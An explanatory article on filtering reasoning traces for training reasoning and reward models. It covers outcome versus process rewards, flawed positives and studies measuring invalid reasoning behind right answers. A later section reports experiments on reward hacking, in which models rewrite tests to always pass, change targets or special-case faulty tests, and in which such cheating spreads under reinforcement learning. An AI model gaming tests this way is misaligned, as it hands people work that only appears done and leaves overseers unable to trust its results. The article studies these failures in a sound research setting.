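# Filtering reasoning traces for reward models: removing unsound chains of thought and selecting consistent, successful trajectories

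## What is a reasoning trace, and where in training is it filtered?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. Models tend to do better on mathematics, logic and programming when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers save these traces and use them to train both the model that wrote them and other models that score its work. Some traces contain false or invented steps. Filtering means finding these traces and either keeping them out of the training data or giving them lower scores during training.

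Suppose a model is asked how much change four friends get if they each buy a 15-euro ticket and pay with a single 100-euro note. A sound trace has two steps, first multiplying 4 by 15 to get a total price of 60 euros, then subtracting 60 from 100 to get 40. The final answer is 40 euros. A trajectory is one complete attempt, including the trace, the final answer and any calls the model makes to a calculator or search engine.

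Papers differ on whether the trace includes the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) counts the answer as the last step of the trace. Newer models often separate the two. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI used a template with one pair of markers around the reasoning and another around the answer, and added a reward for marking off the reasoning properly. A program can then extract the answer and check it without looking at the reasoning. This makes the check easy to run, but it can't detect unsound reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

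### Models that write and models that score

The policy model, which developers want to improve, writes the solutions. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. For Uesato and colleagues, an action is the next step of a solution, given the problem and the steps so far. On the ticket problem, writing "four tickets cost 60 euros" is one action.

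A reward model scores or compares what the policy model writes. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, such as 0.93 for the ticket solution. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), developers usually put one extra layer on top of a pretrained language model and train it, often on pairs of responses, so that the better one scores higher. Nobody can see why such a model gave a particular score. A generative reward model writes a reasoning trace of its own and then gives a verdict. For example, it reads two solutions to the ticket problem, writes "A gets 4 times 15 wrong", and ends with "B". *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes how to get a number from a generative reward model too, by taking the log-probability that the model assigns to the letter of the verdict.

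Reward models also differ in how much of a trajectory they score. An outcome reward model scores the result, for instance giving 0.9 to the answer 40. A process reward model scores each step, for instance giving 0.98 to the multiplication and 0.97 to the subtraction. The first wrong step would score near zero. Scoring steps requires step labels, which Uesato and colleagues obtained by having people mark the first major mistake in each solution. Process reward models can also be generative. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers models that write a critique of a step before scoring it.

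When a program can check the answer, developers often use a plain outcome reward instead of a reward model. *F-GRPO* (2026) defines this as a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one. The check is simple, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it is brittle, because it can reject a correct solution in an unexpected format. It can also accept a faulty solution, which is harder to notice.

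### Imitation, rejection sampling and reinforcement

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce examples by raising the probability of each next token in them. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, describes this as learning form. The model picks up the format and shape of a good answer, and at best it becomes as good as whoever wrote the examples. Because the procedure treats every token as correct, the model also learns to write any false steps the examples contain.

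Good examples are expensive when people have to write them, so developers can use rejection sampling instead. They have the model generate many trajectories, keep those that pass a test, and fine-tune it on those. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced an early form of this method, the Self-Taught Reasoner. They needed a large set of questions with known answers but only a handful of examples with written-out reasoning. They prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, with those examples and had it attempt the questions. They discarded every trace that ended in a wrong answer, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next batch of traces. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, rose from 36.6% with prompting alone to 68.8%, compared with 60.0% when the same model was fine-tuned to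 answer without reasoning.

The loop stalls on questions the model never gets right, because they contribute no examples. Zelikman and colleagues added a step called rationalization for these questions. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write a trace leading to that answer, and deleted the hint from the stored example, as though the model had found the answer unaided. Accuracy rose to 72.5%.

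The procedure assumes, as Zelikman and colleagues state, that traces ending in right answers are better than traces ending in wrong ones. It does not check the steps. When they sampled with more randomness to collect more traces, they got more right answers reached through wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

Rejection sampling has since become a regular stage in larger pipelines. DeepSeek-AI placed it between two rounds of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 and kept only the correct responses, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) finds that sampling from the model as it changes during training gives clearly better results in the later stages than sampling from the starting model. Some pipelines also filter on the quality of the reasoning. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026)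 describes a filter that rated both the reasoning and the final answer and kept only samples that received the top score of 5 on all five dimensions. When there is no known answer, developers can use the most common answer among several samples, a method called self-consistency.

Reinforcement learning also works on trajectories that the model writes itself, but it scores them and adjusts the model as it goes. The simplest update weights each trajectory by its reward, so if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the wrong trajectories drop out. Zelikman and colleagues present STaR's filter as an approximation to this update. Later algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward, which makes trajectories that score below the baseline less likely instead of ignoring them.

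Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes its baseline from the attempts themselves. The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy model, to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples a group of *n* trajectories for the same problem, scores them, and computes an advantage for each:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

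Here rᵢ is the reward of trajectory *i*, and "std" is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Verma uses a group of four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right attempts get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. Giving wrong attempts a reward of −1 instead of 0 leads to the same advantages. The update raises the probability of the tokens in trajectories with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, with a limit on how much a single step can gain from changing a probability. If all the attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

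With an outcome reward, every token in a trajectory gets the same advantage, so training reinforces or discourages good and bad steps alike. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation adds a bias by increasing advantages on problems where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 attempts per question. If eight are right, each right one has an advantage of 1, but if only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9. Training therefore reinforces a lone right answer to a hard problem unusually strongly, whether or not its steps make sense.

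Outcome rewards can still work. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and proper format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company kept neural reward models out of this training because it had found that policy models learn to exploit them during long runs.

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose that the policy model makes four attempts at the ticket problem, and that a program rewards the answer 40.

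| Attempt | Steps | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 15 = 60; 100 − 60 = 40 | 40 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 × 15 = 50; 100 − 50 = 40 | 40 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 × 15 = 50; 100 − 50 = 50 | 50 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 × 15 = 60; 100 − 60 = 30 | 30 | 0 | −1 |

Attempt 2 calculates a ticket total that is ten euros too low, then makes a ten-euro subtraction error that cancels the first. Its final answer, 40, is correct, so a filter on final answers keeps the trace. Fine-tuning on the traces it keeps trains the model to write both "4 × 15 = 50" and "4 × 15 = 60". GRPO gives attempt 2 the same advantage as attempt 1, which is sound. Attempt 3 gets an advantage of −1 even though it has one error fewer than attempt 2, because it makes the same multiplication error but subtracts correctly.

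Attempt 2 is a flawed positive, which *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines as a trace with steps x₁, …, xₙ whose final answer equals the reference answer but in which some step xₜ is logically invalid. This is meant to include guessed answers and skipped steps as well as plain mistakes. A workable test for invalidity is the rule Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators, under which a step contains a major mistake if what it states is incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution.

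Uesato and colleagues also explain why these cases should be measured separately. Anyone with an answer key can filter out bad traces that end in wrong answers, but those that end in right answers are much harder to remove. They matter in settings such as teaching, where a student needs the correct steps as well as the result.

A trace can also go wrong when its arithmetic is correct. In a fifth attempt, the model might write that groups of four get ten euros off and that the booking fee is ten euros, so the friends pay 60 and get 40 back. The problem mentions neither a discount nor a fee. This is hallucinated reasoning, which means steps or stated reasons that are invented, false, or unsupported by the problem or the text being judged. The false products in attempts 2 and 3 are also hallucinated reasoning, but attempt 3 is not a flawed positive, because its answer is wrong and an ordinary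 answer check removes it.

Real traces are often stranger than constructed ones. Zelikman and colleagues give a CommonsenseQA question that asks what a small dog is likely barking up after a squirrel has run home. The model reasoned that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. The filter keeps such a trace because the answer is correct, even though the reasoning doesn't support it.

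### Solutions and judgements

The traces in these examples are solutions written by a policy model. Developers also filter the judgements that a generative reward model writes. A judgement's result counts as right when its verdict matches a known label, usually a human annotator's preference. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, within a limit of 100. The human expert preferred response B, partly because response A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but its stated reasons included B's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", and it had not checked the lengths. An outcome reward would still give this judgement full credit because the verdict matches the expert's.

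Checking only the final answer lets through more bad reasoning in judgement tasks than in arithmetic, because guessing is easier. Zelikman and colleagues note that a random choice among five options is right about 20% of the time regardless of the reasoning, and that two-way decisions let through many poor traces. They left filtering bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) argues that a right answer is decent evidence of sound steps in arithmetic but not in most logical reasoning tasks. When a reward model chooses between two responses, a random guess passes the verdict check half the time. A reward model that has learned bad reasons can also harm the policy model, whose outputs it scores.

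### A right answer, a valid trace and a faithful trace

The correctness of a trace's answer is separate from the validity of its steps, as attempt 2 shows. A third property is faithfulness, which means that the trace records how the model actually reached its answer.

STaR's hints show that a trace can be valid without being faithful. A model given the correct answer, 40, and asked for the working may well write the sound two-step trace, even though it had the answer before it started. Zelikman and colleagues found a more obvious case in a question about a man who buys coffee while he waits for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then gave "train station", which was the correct option. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned, from training examples with hints, that the hinted answer is always the final one. A trace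 can also be faithful but invalid, as when a model really does multiply 4 by 15 as 50 and writes that down.

An answer can be checked by comparing it with a reference, and a human or machine can check validity by going through the steps. Neither check can establish whether the trace is faithful, because a model that worked the problem out and one that had the answer beforehand can write the same sentences. The filters that developers apply to training data mostly test the answer and the steps, so an unfaithful trace can pass.

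## How common is faulty reasoning behind right answers, and does training on it do harm?

Finding out how many right answers rest on invalid steps requires reading the solutions, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did by hand in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They work on Alibaba's Qwen team and examined one of its own models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem in four sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The researchers then annotated a random sample of the solutions with right answers. A substantial share contained faulty steps, and the share grew as the problems got harder.

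ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution, also includes solutions that reach the right answer despite faulty steps: 7 from GSM8K, 94 from MATH, 161 from OlympiadBench and 259 from Omni-MATH. These are counts, not rates, so they are weaker evidence than the annotation. Ding and colleagues estimate in *FAPO* that 20 to 40% of right answers come from flawed reasoning.

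Right answers are more often backed by faulty reasoning on harder problems. This matters for training because GRPO reinforces a right answer especially strongly when it is the only one among the attempts at a hard problem. Checking only the answer is therefore least reliable on the problems where each accepted solution influences training most.

### Six kinds of flaw

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward alone. After an automated first pass, four annotators reviewed solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks in which the model had reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. They sorted the flaws into six types.

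| Type | Example | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero | 34 | 26% |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 | 17% |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for all *n* | 21 | 16% |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct value after confused working, with no derivation | 21 | 16% |
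| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the relevant case | 18 | 14% |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 | 11% |

One solution can contain several of these flaws. Asked to find pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. It checked that pair only for *n* = 1, presented it as the only solution, and made a calculation error that didn't affect the answer.

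Some types of flaw are much more serious than others. A teacher might mark a missing check that *x* isn't zero, but a student could fix it in one line, whereas a miracle step leaves no argument to repair. The most common type is also one of the mildest, so any figure for "flawed" solutions depends heavily on how strict the annotators are.

To investigate where the correct value in a miracle step comes from, Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer, with no written reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely candidates. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include it only about 6% of the time. The candidates included the correct answer for 83% of problems where the model had written a miracle step, against 63% for the other types of flaw.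 Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorized some of the answers during pretraining. The results are consistent with this, but they show only that the model could produce the correct answer without written reasoning, and the 83% comes from a small group of problems.

These flaws can change the apparent ability of a model. Researchers often count a problem as solved if any one of many attempts ends in the right answer. When Mang and colleagues also required sound reasoning, their outcome-trained model solved only 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems within 1,024 attempts, 31.2 percentage points below the ordinary score. (The paper's proposed remedy is a reward that grades whole solutions against a rubric for each problem.)

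Stronger models from 2025 made the same kinds of mistake. Mang and colleagues gave them 32 problems, and the reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26, and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose these problems because every right answer their own small model had given to them had flawed reasoning, so the figures don't estimate how often the stronger models make such mistakes in general.

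### A benchmark where a program can check every step

Mang and colleagues had solutions read by hand, and had to drop four problems because the annotators couldn't solve them or weren't sure they understood the solution. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using iGSM, a synthetic benchmark of grade-school word problems. A program generates each problem, so there is an exact record of which quantities a solution has to compute and what each depends on.

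One problem in the paper concerns manatees in a salt marsh. It gives these facts, in scrambled order:

- Each manatee has 18 of an organ called the ileum.
- The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each salt marsh.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs there are in each salt marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The walruses are irrelevant. The other quantities form a dependency graph, with an arrow from one quantity to another if the second depends on the first.

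| Quantity | Computed from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | Given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | Ilea per manatee, and the constant 3 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | Salivary glands and ilea per manatee | 39, which becomes 16 |
| Organs per marsh | Manatees per marsh and organs per manatee | 336, which becomes 14 |

A trace in iGSM defines one quantity per sentence and gives it a one-letter name. The checker parses the trace into these definitions and accepts it as valid if every name in a calculation has an earlier definition, each step uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph prescribes, the arithmetic is right modulo 23, and the trace ends with the quantity in the question. The program separately compares the final answer with the true one.

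Checking a step's inputs catches errors that checking its arithmetic would miss. Suppose a trace computes the organs per manatee by adding the number of manatees per marsh, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea. The manatee and salivary gland counts happen to be equal, so the sum is still 21 + 18 and the final answer is still 14. But the step has added animals to organs, so the checker rejects the trace.

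The checker doesn't test whether a step adds or multiplies its inputs, so a trace can pass even if it combines the right quantities in the wrong way.

Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems needing up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, some harder than any in training. The last column below covers invalid traces that reached right answers. It gives the share that had no fault in form or arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem.

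| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces with no fault in form or arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 63.2% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

On familiar problems, right answers almost always came with a valid trace, but on problems with 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 right answers came with an invalid trace. The checker couldn't parse 352 of these, and another 14 used or defined names wrongly. None contained an arithmetic error. The remaining 384 looked like proper solutions but used a wrong input or, in a few cases, a quantity that wasn't in the problem.

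As a rough estimate from these counts, a filter that checked only the answer, the form of the trace and the arithmetic would keep 2,010 solutions at this level. About 19% of them (384) would be invalid.

The headline figure depends partly on peculiarities of the benchmark. In 234 of the 384 cases, the faulty step produced the correct value by chance, as in the manatee example. Counting those traces as valid, as a less strict reader might, would lower the invalid share from 31.6% to about 22%. In another 119 cases, a later step multiplied a wrong value by zero, removing its effect, which is common when all numbers are between 0 and 22. Such coincidences are rarer in ordinary mathematics, but the types of flaw that Mang and colleagues found suggest that faulty steps there can lead to right answers in other ways.

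Repeated training runs gave similar overall results. The share of right answers with valid traces was 68% in two separate runs and 71% in a run twice as long, although accuracy at 23 operations differed by about ten points between the two shorter runs. These models are tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about large commercial ones. But the results show that a model can give right answers with invalid traces even when every training example was sound and nothing rewarded it for hiding anything.

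### What happens when the training traces are broken

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately damaged traces and measured how often they still got the right answer. In the "swapped" condition, each problem had its own correct answer but the trace of an unrelated problem. In the "shuffled" conditions, the researchers shuffled all the tokens in the first 10%, 30% or more of each trace's sentences and left the rest intact. They trained another model to give the answer without a trace.

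| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

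The model with swapped traces answered 82% of problems in the training range correctly, though none of its own traces were valid. The irrelevant traces didn't help, since the model with no trace did better, at 88%. Almost half of the test problems in this range need four operations or fewer, and models can apparently solve those without a useful trace. On problems with 15 operations, the swapped model got only 20% right, and on harder ones it scored about as well as a program that always answers 0, which is right about 15% of the time. Its 82% therefore isn't strong evidence that the content of a trace doesn't matter.

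The result for lightly shuffled traces is harder to dismiss. With 10% of the sentences shuffled, accuracy matched that of the model trained on valid traces at every level, including the hardest. None of this model's traces passed the checker either, because it had learned to begin each one with an unreadable block. The result is surprising partly because the checker counts a whole trace as invalid if one sentence is unreadable. About 79% of the tokens were still in order, and the shuffled part still contained all the names and numbers. A valid trace also has to start with a quantity given in the problem, so the shuffling partly affected the easiest step. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, accuracy at 20 operations fell by almost half, but it was still far above the 18% of the model without traces.

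These experiments support the fairly narrow claim that a trace can be useful to a model without being a valid derivation, but that on long problems most of it has to be in order. Puduppully and colleagues reject the broader conclusion that chains of thought don't matter. They contrast their results with maze-solving experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which models trained on unrelated traces sometimes did best on unfamiliar mazes. One explanation they suggest is that the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout within the same fixed grid, whereas harder iGSM problems need more steps in sequence.

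Developers also want more from a trace than accuracy. The lightly shuffled model gave as many right answers as the clean one, but its traces were useless to a student or a step-by-step grader. Models also reproduced subtler patterns in their training traces. A model trained on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, needed or not, avoided unnecessary steps in only 40% of its traces at 15 operations, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces.

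### Does removing wrong answers improve accuracy?

If models can learn well despite some faulty text, filtering it out may bring little benefit. The largest set of experiments on this question is in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project to build open training data for reasoning models. The researchers had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, write solutions and fine-tuned a smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on them. For each filter, they generated 63,200 solutions and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. They also trained on 31,600 solutions chosen at random and on the full 63,200.

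For mathematics data, no filter beat random selection. The average score over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science was 41.6% with random selection and 40.0% when GPT verified the solutions. The gap was wider on the mathematics benchmarks alone, at 64.8% against 61.4%. Training on all the solutions gave 41.9% but used twice as much data, so random selection is the fairer comparison. A filter based on a text classifier did best for code and keeping the longest answers did best for science, but neither clearly outperformed training on all the solutions. Guha and colleagues therefore did not filter answers for their final set of 1.2 million examples. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, 15 points more than a model of the same size that DeepSeek-AI had trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

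It's surprising that verification made things worse, and the experiment doesn't show why. Verification may remove hard problems along with wrong solutions, because most mistakes occur on hard problems. A long attempt at a hard problem may teach a student model useful methods even if the final answer is wrong. DeepSeek-R1 may also have made so few mistakes on these problems that filtering could help little, or GPT may have rejected too many good solutions.

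*OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images as well as text, also found that filtering can hurt. Performance fell when its developers removed very short examples, and again when they filtered by difficulty. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety among the answers and kept all 583,000 examples. Neither test filtered by correctness, so the results are not evidence that training on wrong reasoning is harmless.

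The experiments in *OpenThoughts* compare filters based mainly on the answer or on surface features such as length, so they don't show whether a better filter on the reasoning itself would help. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that training on different sets of traces can give very different results even when every trace passes an answer check. They collected solutions to the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, kept only those with right answers, and fine-tuned four smaller models on each set. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.5% after training on the DeepSeek traces and 54.6% after training on the gpt-oss traces. Llama3.1-8B scored 29.5% and 50.5%, respectively.

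The DeepSeek traces often jumped to a new idea before following up the last one, and the student models picked up the same habit. When Li and colleagues randomly deleted steps from the training traces, models trained on the gpt-oss traces got much worse, but those trained on the DeepSeek traces barely suffered and sometimes improved. Removing the DeepSeek traces with the most branching raised the average score by 3.6 points. So the content of a trace can matter a great deal to accuracy, but the harm here came from switching approaches too often rather than from invalid reasoning. A trace can try five approaches and drop four of them without making any false statements.

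The evidence, then, favours keeping a large and varied set of traces for accuracy, and only weakly supports removing every trace with a wrong answer or a bad step. These data-curation studies scored models only on benchmark accuracy, and none tested whether the traces taught a model to cheat.

### A small number of exploits and what reinforcement learning did with them

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Countdown-Code*. Their task is based on the Countdown number game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The model can edit two program files, one containing the problem with a blank for the solution and the other containing a test that checks the solution. The intended approach is to fill in the blank, but a model can also pass by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always reports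 success. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining the reward without doing the task. Because the arithmetic is simple, the researchers could check separately whether the model had solved the original problem.

They first collected about 16,000 traces from o4-mini and applied the usual outcome filter, keeping the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were exploits. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution.

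Khalifa and colleagues then compared models that went straight into reinforcement learning with models first fine-tuned on these traces. Both groups received a reward for passing the test and a small reward for format. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers fine-tuned the other six and repeated the reinforcement learning. These six almost never cheated at first, but the rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80 and 90% during training and passed 96% in the final evaluation. As the cheating spread, the models solved fewer problems honestly.

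The cheating rate stayed near zero throughout for Llama3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. To test whether more exploits would overcome this resistance, the researchers trained three small models on sets of 2,000 traces in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Cheating began later with 5% than with the larger shares. Llama3.2-3B, which had stayed below 20% in the earlier test, eventually reached about 80% with all three mixtures.

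A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. A handful of examples in the fine-tuning data may be enough to make an exploit appear among the sampled attempts, and the reward then reinforces it. The form of the cheating supports this account. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been fine-tuned on examples of the exploits, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had started cheating without such examples, changed the target instead.

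The behaviour also carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the researchers showed the models some of the tests and had another model judge whether each solution that passed them was cheating, for example by copying expected outputs into the code. The cheating rate rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The judge's agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial, so these figures are approximate, but the increase is large.

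When Khalifa and colleagues used better filtering to remove the exploits from the fine-tuning data and then ran the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero. The trained model solved about 78% of the problems without cheating, more than under any other countermeasure they tried. Filtering helped both behaviour and accuracy here, unlike in the *OpenThoughts* results.

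The two findings are compatible because their settings differ. *OpenThoughts* used supervised fine-tuning alone, so no later stage could amplify a rare habit. In Countdown-Code, the reward in the second stage had the same loophole as the filter in the first. Khalifa and colleagues point out that ordinary mathematics training, where a program compares the answer with a known one, has no comparable loophole.

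These exploits also have wrong answers that pass only because the test is faulty, so they aren't flawed positives. The experiment is good evidence that an outcome filter can let through a few harmful traces with large consequences, but it doesn't show what happens when the outputs are correct.

### Training on reasoning about cheating

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A model can pass all the tests only by adding a special case to its program for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. When they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to add a special case, it hacked 28% of the time.

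The researchers then sampled ten attempts per problem and used a language model as a judge to select the ones without a hack. They checked many of the selected solutions by hand and found two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with code free of hacks. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests by any means, much as STaR removes its hints, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on what remained.

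On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, hacking decreased, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The traces suggest why. Although the code was honest, half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers. The model noted that a test expected the wrong result and considered adding a condition to get around it, but wrote the correct function. A filter on outputs would keep this trace, and a filter on the validity of steps might too, since it contains no mathematical mistake. But with the original instruction removed, training on the trace teaches a model to think about gaming the tests without being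 asked.

Training on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with. For a model that already cheats often, examples that end honestly may outweigh the suspicious reasoning. Even so, every model the researchers tested hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it. Models can sometimes pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection to it, which is called subliminal learning, but this tends to depend on the two models sharing the same starting point. Because the pattern held across different models, Azarbal and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning couldn't account for the whole effect.

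The experiment is small and artificial. It covers one kind of coding task, and the researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. It also lacks an important comparison with training on the honest code alone, with the traces removed. If the reasoning spreads the habit, the increase should disappear in that case. Several readers proposed this test when the work appeared, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable.

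## When does agreement among samples identify sound reasoning?

The filters described so far need a known answer, a test program or someone to read the traces. When a question has none of these, developers can use self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and others introduced in 2022. It takes a vote among several samples, based on the idea that a hard problem often has several routes to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Researchers also look for agreement between saved versions of a model, between answers from intermediate points of a trace, and between methods of labelling steps, but the simplest case is a vote among complete solutions from one model.

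### The arithmetic of a vote

The model writes *n* solutions to the same problem, with enough randomness that they differ. A program extracts the final answer aᵢ from each solution and selects the most common one:

â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

The term 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 if solution *i* ends in the answer *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for *a*. "Arg max" picks the answer with the most votes.

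Suppose that a problem has two possible answers and that each of five independent samples has a 0.6 chance of being right. The vote is right if at least three samples are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to get exactly three or four right samples out of five. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If each sample has only a 0.4 chance of being right, voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. Adding more samples strengthens whichever outcome is already more likely, so with 101 samples the vote is right about 98% of the time when the chance is 0.6 and about 2% of the time when it is 0.4.

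With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 40% of samples are right and the rest are scattered over many wrong answers, a vote over many samples still picks the right answer, but it picks a wrong one if 45% of samples give that same wrong answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that, when there are two possible answers, collecting more samples reduces only one kind of error. A majority vote over a small sample can miss the model's most likely answer by chance. If each of *m* samples is right with probability ρ, the chance of this is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as *m* grows. But if the most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to pick it. Without a known answer, a developer can't tell that this has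 happened, because a large majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

The binomial formula also gives the wrong result when it is applied to a model's average accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time on six problems out of ten and 7.5% of the time on the other four averages 60%. A majority vote of five samples is almost always right on the six and almost always wrong on the four, so its accuracy is still 60%, not the 68% the formula gives. Repeated sampling doesn't help on the four hard problems because the samples share an error.

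The vote also doesn't depend on the steps. In the ticket problem, the four attempts ended in 40, 40, 50 and 30. The vote correctly picks 40 without an answer key, but one of the two traces that reached 40 is the one whose errors cancel. A vote that picks the right answer accepts the same traces as an answer key, including the flawed positives, while a vote that picks a wrong answer rejects every trace with the right one. Voting on answers is therefore at best as good as an answer key at filtering reasoning.

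### The vote as a filter and as a reward

An answer that training treats as correct because samples agree on it is a pseudo-label. Developers can use it as the answer key in rejection sampling. In reinforcement learning, the reward for trajectory *i* becomes

rᵢ = 1[aᵢ = â]

The rest of the algorithm stays the same. On the ticket problem, GRPO would compute the same advantages from this reward as from the true answer.

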